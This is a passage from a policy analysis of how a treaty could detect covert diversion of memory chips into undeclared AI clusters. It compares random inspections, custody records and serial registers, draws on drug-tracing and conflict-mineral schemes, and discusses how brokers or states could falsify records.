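Under purely random checks, a buyer who splits orders is more likely to be caught, because two hundred small consignments give inspectors ten times as many chances as twenty large ones. Splitting an order into ten helps the buyer only if each piece is less than a tenth as likely to lead to detection as the whole order. That could easily happen, because an inspectorate short of staff would concentrate on large orders, and an agreement would probably exempt small ones. In the last row, inspectors check small consignments at a twentieth of the rate for large ones, and the buyer does better by splitting.

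If inspectors ignored the size of consignments when choosing which to check, a buyer trying to avoid inspection would do best to combine everything into one order. Equipping 10,000 cards with 80 GB each takes 100,000 chips of 8 GB, which a single truck could carry. Inspectors should therefore visit the buyers of all very large consignments and a random sample of the rest.

The formula also assumes that each check succeeds or fails independently of the others. If one front company receives all 200 consignments and has a convincing factory to show visitors, an officer who believes it once will probably believe it again. In the extreme case, every check on that company succeeds or every one fails, and the chance of detection can't rise above *d* however many consignments inspectors visit. If *d* is one-fifth, that limit is 20%. Sending different officers, arriving unannounced and comparing the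 company's purchases with its sales would help more than repeating the same kind of visit.

More staff would be affordable by comparison. If the spot market was worth between $0.5 billion and $2.7 billion in the last quarter of 2025, there were between 10,000 and 54,000 sales that quarter, assuming an average consignment of $50,000. At that rate, checking 2% of sales would take about 800–4,300 visits a year, or between six and thirty officers making 147 visits each. Checking 20% would take about 55–300 officers. That would be a large inspectorate, but not an unreasonable one for a treaty between great powers.

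Those officers would also generate a lot of leads. If their results resembled the Russia-related checks, about a fifth of visits would end without a favourable rating, or 160–860 cases a year at 2% coverage. Random checks might turn up fewer problems than BIS's targeted ones did, or more, since small brokers move offices and keep poor records. Most of the cases would probably involve surplus stock, tax evasion or a closed business. To find out which ones involved a covert cluster, the verifier would have to trace the chips to their next owner, who might well be another broker.

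## Could chain-of-custody records do what end-use checks cannot?

An inspector who visits a broker can find out who has the chips now only if the broker names the buyer. A chain-of-custody scheme would require every holder to record the buyer at the time of sale, so a verifier could look up the latest holder without visiting everyone in between.

Existing proposals for chain-of-custody records concern AI processors. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests requiring producers, sellers and resellers to report transfers of AI chips, and giving each chip a physical identifier. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would also record each chip's declared use and add customs inspections and surprise visits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would hold the latest holder on record responsible if someone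 diverts a chip. That rule would suit memory too, because it gives every company a reason to vet its buyers.

Tracking memory would be a much bigger job, however. Assuming 2 GB per chip, the world makes about 20 billion DRAM chips a year, roughly a thousand times the total number of frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted.

### Three ways to keep the record

In the simplest design, the memory maker issues a paper certificate for each lot, listing the part number, lot number and quantity. Each seller adds the buyer's name and passes on a copy with the goods. A seller who splits a lot also records how many chips each buyer received. Memory makers already label reels by lot, so issuing the certificates would cost them little. Module makers would have to log which lots went into each production run. Brokers would have to keep lots apart or list every lot that a mixed tray might contain.

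A dishonest broker can exploit this design without forging anything. Suppose it buys 4,000 surplus LPDDR5X chips with a genuine certificate. It sells them without papers to a board maker supplying a covert cluster, then attaches the certificate to 4,000 recovered chips of the same type and sells those to an honest buyer. The certificate matches the type and number of chips, so only testing the chips could reveal the swap.

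With mass-balance books, each company reports its opening stock, purchases from each supplier, chips used or scrapped, sales to each customer and closing stock every quarter. The verifier checks each reported sale against the buyer's report of the same purchase. DRAM makers and module makers already have most of these figures but would have to convert them from money into numbers of each type of chip. Resellers would have to count their stock regularly and let inspectors into their warehouses.

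This design doesn't require anyone to keep lots apart. In the example with four owners, the broker's mixing made it impossible to tell whose chips ended up on the AI cards. The books wouldn't show that either, but a verifier looking for a cluster mostly doesn't need it. The verifier needs to know that 5,000 chips went to a board maker.

A company that diverts chips has to make its books balance, so it will record the missing ones where nobody can count them, such as under scrap, repairs or sales to private customers. It could also name a front company that reports a matching purchase. Comparing the two companies' books would not reveal the lie, though it would expose a company that lied alone. Honest errors can also hide missing chips. With an error of 0.1%, a company that handles 100 million chips a year could divert about 330,000 before its books reliably showed a loss.

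The most demanding design is a register of serial numbers. The memory maker enters each chip's number and first owner. At each sale, the seller enters the numbers and the buyer confirms them. A module or board maker links the chips' numbers to that of the finished module or board, and a recycler who strips the board ends that link. This requires every chip to have a unique number, which is certain only for HBM.

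If the maker linked the label on a sealed reel to the numbers stored in the chips inside, resellers could identify the chips by scanning the label. The label proves little once somebody opens the reel. Reading the number stored in an LPDDR chip then requires powering it up in a tester, which few small brokers are likely to own. A dishonest broker could therefore record a sale to a phone repair company that never receives the chips, and the register would show nothing wrong until somebody looked for them.

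*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that random audits would probably catch diversion, because a data centre for frontier training needs so many AI chips. The argument is much less convincing for memory. Ten thousand cards with 80 GB each use about one part in 50,000 of world output, so an auditor would have to trace some 150,000 randomly chosen memory chips to have a 95% chance of picking at least one from those cards. Most of the 150,000 would be in individuals' phones and computers. If 1.5% of the entries were wrong for innocent reasons, the audit would also turn up about 2,250 other discrepancies.

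### Tracing medicines, minerals and electronic parts

That error rate comes from the American system for tracing prescription medicines, probably the closest working equivalent to a serial register. According to Hello Pharma's *DSCSA Compliance Solutions*, a software seller's guide, each package carries a product code, serial number, lot number and expiry date. Companies exchange these details electronically as they trade the packages.

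Setting this up has taken a long time. Congress passed the law in 2013, and its main requirements took effect in November 2023, according to IntuitionLabs' *DSCSA EPCIS Exception Handling* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then exempted companies that weren't ready. Those exemptions ended in May 2025 for manufacturers, August for wholesalers and November for larger pharmacies, according to the Partnership for DSCSA Governance's *PDG Stabilization Survey Results Report* (2025). The FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* gives small pharmacies until 27 November 2027. Until then, their suppliers may have to keep accommodating customers outside the full system, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026). The last companies in the chain will join 14 years after the law passed, unless the FDA extends the deadline again.

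The larger companies now do fairly well. RAPS's *Most distributors met DSCSA requirements by August* reports a survey by the distributors' trade association in which the median rate of accurate data exchange was 98.5% for individual items. A 1.5% error rate across 20 billion memory chips would produce 300 million wrong entries at every handover, while 10,000 cards with 80 GB each contain only 100,000 chips of 8 GB. The comparison is rough because the figure is a median from an industry survey and companies can correct errors later. But memory brokers are unlikely to do better than medicine wholesalers who had a decade to prepare.

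Some of the remaining problems would be familiar in the memory trade. RAPS's *FDA officials resist calls to further delay DSCSA* reports complaints that companies send inaccurate or incomplete data to their trading partners. Hogan Lovells' *DSCSA supply chain rules in 2026, and how upstream partners can de-risk* describes trouble with drop shipments, in which goods go straight to the pharmacy while a wholesaler handles the sale. Pharmacies say they can see little of the data for these shipments. Memory brokers who introduce a buyer to a seller without handling the goods would create the same gap.

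Medicine tracking also benefits from buyers' cooperation, which a memory register could not secure from covert buyers. A pharmacy wants genuine medicine, so it has good reason to refuse a package without a record. The operator of a covert cluster would much rather buy chips without a record, and would help the seller hide the sale.

Conflict-mineral schemes audit smelters and refiners instead of tracing every item. They cover tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, which armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo have mined or taxed. Many small mines produce the ore and almost every electronics company uses the metal, but all of it has to pass through a few hundred smelters and refiners. Auditors visit these plants, check the papers for incoming ore and compare that ore with the metal that leaves. Electronics companies then ask their suppliers which smelters they use.

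Smelters still depend on paperwork from the mines. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness alleged that traders in eastern Congo were putting an approved scheme's tags on ore from other mines. The scheme rejected the allegations. The alleged method is essentially the certificate swap described above.

The memory supply chain is narrowest at the few companies that make the chips, which helps a verifier less than the smelter helps an auditor of minerals. The auditor wants to know where metal came from, which depends on what happened before the smelter, but a verifier wants to know where memory went, and most of that happens after it leaves the manufacturer. Auditing Samsung or Micron would identify the first buyers and little more. HBM, unlike LPDDR and GDDR, also passes through a second narrow point, the packaging plant, and the United States has begun to regulate such plants more tightly.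 Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that since November 2026 chip fabricators and packaging companies have needed a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the designer isn't approved or authorised.

Aerospace and defence companies have standards against counterfeit parts, such as SAE International's AS5553 for buyers and AS6081 for independent distributors. Under these standards, buyers should prefer the original maker and its authorised distributors, ask for documents that trace a part back to its maker, and test the part more thoroughly when the documents are incomplete. There seems to be no good public measure of how many counterfeits this keeps out, and the tests can't detect diversion. The standards deal sensibly with missing documents, because a gap makes a part more expensive to accept without requiring the buyer to assume it is fake.

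### What section 5949 asks of sellers

Section 5949 of the US defence act for 2023 will show how well ordinary electronics companies know whose chips they are selling. From 23 December 2027, federal agencies may not buy electronic products that contain chips from the Chinese companies CXMT, YMTC or SMIC. The FAR Council, which writes the government's purchasing rules, proposed the detailed rules in February in *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026). It does not appear to have published a final version yet.

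National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips* notes that the ban covers off-the-shelf goods and even the smallest purchases, so an agency couldn't buy one laptop with CXMT memory. But unlike an earlier ban on Chinese telecoms equipment, it doesn't generally stop contractors from using such laptops in their own offices.

It requires only modest proof of origin. Before making an offer, a seller must conduct a "reasonable inquiry" and certify that its products comply. If the seller doesn't know whose chips its products contain, it must get its immediate supplier to inquire and certify, and that supplier may have to ask the next one. Neither sellers nor suppliers need an outside audit. A seller acting in good faith may rely on a supplier's certificate unless it finds a discrepancy or has reason to doubt it.

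The FAR Council considered asking for documents such as a hardware bill of materials, which lists a product's components. It decided against this for now because of the likely cost and how much the electronics industry currently uses such documents. It also expects the penalties for false certification to deter cheating. Mondaq's *US Government Procurement Semiconductor Prohibition Regulation Open for Comments* describes the express certification as groundwork for enforcement. Enforcement is a serious threat to an American contractor but much less so to a module maker in Shenzhen four sales away. Everyone in between could pass on the module maker's false certificate in good faith.

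The ban also exempts much old equipment. Agencies can retain what they bought before the start date and keep using the banned companies' chips as spare parts for it. Commercial products with no alternative source have an extra year.

Even these limited duties would affect many companies. The FAR Council expects 45,900 contractors and 229,500 suppliers to make inquiries. It had no data on the number of suppliers, so it assumed five for every contractor. It estimates the total cost at $530 million in the first year and $1.86 billion over ten years.

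A memory agreement could copy two parts of the proposal. It requires contractors to report a banned chip within 72 hours of discovering it, and it generally protects a company that reports promptly from civil liability if another company made the product. Under similar rules, a broker who discovered that a customer had lied would be safer reporting it than keeping quiet.

Computer makers will probably have to improve their internal records. *PC brands reportedly rush to secure CXMT memory* (Lee, 2026) reported in July that orders for CXMT's DRAM were booked to the end of 2027, almost exactly when the section 5949 ban begins. A brand that uses CXMT memory and also sells to the government will need to keep the two sets of machines apart. But section 5949 concerns only whether a particular product contains a CXMT chip. It doesn't require anyone to trace CXMT's other chips, and the operator of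 a covert cluster has no reason to offer its machines to the US government.

### Four consignments

The three designs give different results when the holders cheat in realistic ways. The table follows four hypothetical consignments.

- **LPDDR chips.** A broker sells 5,000 LPDDR5X chips to a covert cluster's board maker but reports the buyer as a phone repair company.
- **Server modules.** A data centre buys 2,000 new modules, installs 1,500 and secretly passes on 500.
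- **GDDR on graphics cards.** A board maker honestly builds and sells 2,000 graphics cards. A workshop later buys 500 of them second-hand and uses their memory to build 250 cards with twice as much.
- **Recovered server chips.** A recycler strips 1,000 modules made in 2020, before the scheme began, and sells the chips.

| Consignment | Travelling paper | Mass-balance books | Serial register |
|---|---|---|---|
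| LPDDR chips | The trail ends at the broker | The trail leads to the repair company, where a stock count finds no chips unless the company claims to have used them | As with the books, but if inspectors later find the cluster, the serial numbers lead back to the broker |
| Server modules | The data centre's papers still cover all 2,000 | A count finds 500 missing | A count finds 500 missing and shows which ones |
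| GDDR on graphics cards | The trail ends when the cards are sold | The board maker's books balance, and nobody reports the second-hand sales | The register links the chips to cards that went to private buyers |
| Recovered server chips | No papers exist | The recycler reports the chips it sold, but nobody can check how many it started with | No entries exist |

Paperwork that travels with the goods would not expose any of these diversions. The books and the register work well for server modules, which stay at a known address where somebody can count them. Both could expose the LPDDR sale if an inspector visited the repair company and didn't accept its claims about chips used in repairs. Neither would reveal the rebuilt graphics cards or the recovered chips.

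The books do almost as well as the register here, and they are much cheaper because nobody has to read individual chips. The register's main advantage comes after someone has found a cluster, when serial numbers could show which companies supplied it.

### Narrower schemes

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* raises the possibility of tracking only certain chips or volumes, mainly to protect privacy. For memory, this would also save a lot of work.

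The register could cover only large server modules. Servers take about 38% of DRAM by bits, or some 15 EB a year. If all of that were in 64 GB modules, the register would gain at most 240 million entries a year instead of 20 billion. These modules already have serial numbers that software can read, and most go to data centres. Tracking them would make it harder to secretly obtain host memory for a large cluster. It would not cover the memory on the accelerators themselves, and a covert operator could fill its servers with smaller modules or recovered DDR4.

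The newest GDDR would be another candidate. Few companies can build a graphics card around it, and they need a processor for each card, so the verifier could look for board makers with more GDDR than their processors require. But the rebuilt cards sold in China use older GDDR6X, and a designer who wanted to avoid the register could choose LPDDR.

A scheme could also cover every type of chip but end the record at module and board makers, much as medicine tracing ends at the pharmacy. The verifier would get a list of factories with their addresses, stock and production figures. It might discover a company building AI cards without declaring them, which is perhaps the most useful thing a memory record could reveal. Brokers would still have to report their sales, since many chips pass through them on the way to a factory. Once a module or card left the factory, anyone could buy it and remove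 the chips.

Registering memory together with its accelerator would need even fewer entries. A card's record would list its memory type, capacity and any serial numbers the chips have. An inspector could then spot a card that had gained memory, or a scrapped card that had lost it.

Congress may soon create part of the system that this would need. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where advanced AI chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as site inspections, company attestations and signals from the chip. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that a Washington research centre found signals the cheapest option, and that MIT Technology Review describes them as the hardest to evade. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer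 to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which had yet to pass.

Some governments may instead register accelerators where they end up. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Reporting installed memory as well would take little extra work, and inspectors would have reason to visit a site with far more memory than its declared processors need.

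All such combined records cover only accelerators that somebody has declared. If a state secretly made processors domestically, the records would have no entry to link the memory to.

The remaining scheme is an agreement that could require American hyperscalers to destroy the DDR4 from their retired servers in front of an inspector. They probably retire 1.1 to 1.6 billion GB of it a year, or 34 to 50 million 32 GB modules. Destroying it would close the biggest source of recovered chips, but the memory would be worth roughly $4–6 billion a year at the July price in Shenzhen, and its loss would make the shortage worse.

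Registering modules would waste less. While the servers were still running, their owner would read every module's serial number and send the list to the verifier. The recycler would confirm which modules had arrived and report whether each was resold, stripped or shredded. It would also report how many working chips it had recovered and who bought them. The verifier would then have a starting quantity for the recovered chips in the table, which it could compare with the recycler's sales.

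This looks like the best of the narrower schemes for chips already in use, because it starts with a few large owners and includes memory made before any agreement. It would miss smaller businesses that throw out a few dozen modules at a time. Once the recycler removed the chips, the record would list quantities instead of serial numbers. A state could also tell its cloud companies to report old servers as still running, so inspectors would have to count some of those servers.

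### Objections to custody records

Companies are likely to object first to the cost. If each entry cost one cent and each chip changed hands four times, a full register would cost about $800 million a year, or 0.5% of the industry's 2025 revenue. The one cent is a guess, and it would be far too low for any handover where someone had to test loose chips. The cost would be highest, relative to price, for small sales. The FAR Council estimates that a supplier's inquiry about one product costs $380, which is less than 1% of a $50,000 consignment but more than half the price of a $600 order. Exempting small sales would solve this problem, but it would also give covert buyers a reason to place many small orders.

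Industry claims that tracking can't work deserve some scepticism. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet the requirements, though according to Newsroom America they never put this in writing. However, nobody has the control over loose memory chips that Nvidia has over its own processors.

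Trade secrets are a bigger worry for brokers, who make money by knowing suppliers that their customers don't. The verifier could keep the reports confidential, or avoid reading most of them. Seller and buyer could each turn the details of a sale into a code, using a random number printed on the invoice, and send only the code. Matching codes would show that the two records agreed, and the verifier could demand the details of a sample of sales. The verifier would have to read many more records to calculate each company's balance. Companies would also have to trust that the inspectors weren't working for a foreign competitor.

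Stock made before the start date is harder to deal with. Companies could declare what they held on the first day, but one that declared too little would keep a hidden reserve, and one that declared too much could later use the surplus entries to cover chips from elsewhere. Inspectors would need a long time to count a stockpile as large as Apacer's, which was worth about a year's sales.

A scheme could avoid most of this by starting with a memory generation that no one had yet sold. Every chip of that generation would have a record from the beginning, so any without one would be suspect. But the scheme would take several years to cover much of the market, and a covert cluster could use the current generation in the meantime.

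Makers outside the scheme could supply a cluster without creating any records. CXMT probably makes about 3.6 EB of DRAM a year, and 10,000 Qualcomm AI200 cards would need only 0.2% of that. An agreement between the United States and China could bring in all four large memory makers, but an agreement without China would leave a large gap in coverage. The smaller makers matter less because few of them make the newest chips.

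The objection about a state that falsifies its companies' books seems to me the hardest to answer.

 

Records expose false reports because buyers and sellers usually have different interests, but a government that controls both can make their entries agree. It could have CXMT report a sale to a domestic phone company and have that company report making phones it never built. A foreign verifier would have honest records to compare only where the chips or phones crossed a border. For everything else, it would have to count goods, visit factories and buy phones to check that they exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly concludes that a data centre operator could probably falsify a simple register of how its AI chips are used unless someone re-ran the work.

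### Would a missing record be evidence of anything?

A missing record is weak evidence of diversion while most legitimately traded memory also lacks one. The table shows how likely it is that a consignment without a complete record has been diverted, assuming that one consignment in a thousand is.

| Honest consignments without a complete record | Diverted consignments without one | Chance that a consignment without a record is a diversion |
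|---|---|---|
| 80% | All | 0.1% |
| 10% | All | 1% |
| 1.5% | All | 6% |
| 1.5% | Half | 3% |

In the top row, which might resemble the first years of a scheme, the verifier learns almost nothing from a missing record, because the chance of diversion was already 0.1%. If memory traders became as accurate as medicine distributors, a missing record would raise that chance about sixtyfold, but 94 of every 100 suspicious consignments would still be innocent. The verifier could use such evidence to choose whom to inspect, but not to accuse a government of cheating. In the bottom row, half of the diverted consignments have convincing false records and attract no attention.

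Finding that recorded chips are missing gives a verifier much better evidence than finding chips that have no record. If the register lists a company as the latest holder of 5,000 chips, an honest company can normally show the chips, the products they went into, or a sale that the buyer confirms. A company that can do none of these has something to explain, even if most other memory has no record. The verifier would still need a reason to visit that company rather than one of thousands of others.

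Ordinary sales records can help once investigators know which company to investigate. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) describes an American investigation, opened in 2024, into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of export violations. In May 2025 officials asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. The government didn't add Megaspeed to the Entity List until November 2026, and it hasn't said how much the records contributed.

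Regulators can also attach consequences to a missing record without treating it as proof. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips requires exporters to obtain records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead. A memory agreement could apply the same rule to large sales of new chips, making a buyer with no records wait for an inspection. This requirement would delay many honest buyers at first, and a covert buyer could still turn to sellers who ignored it.
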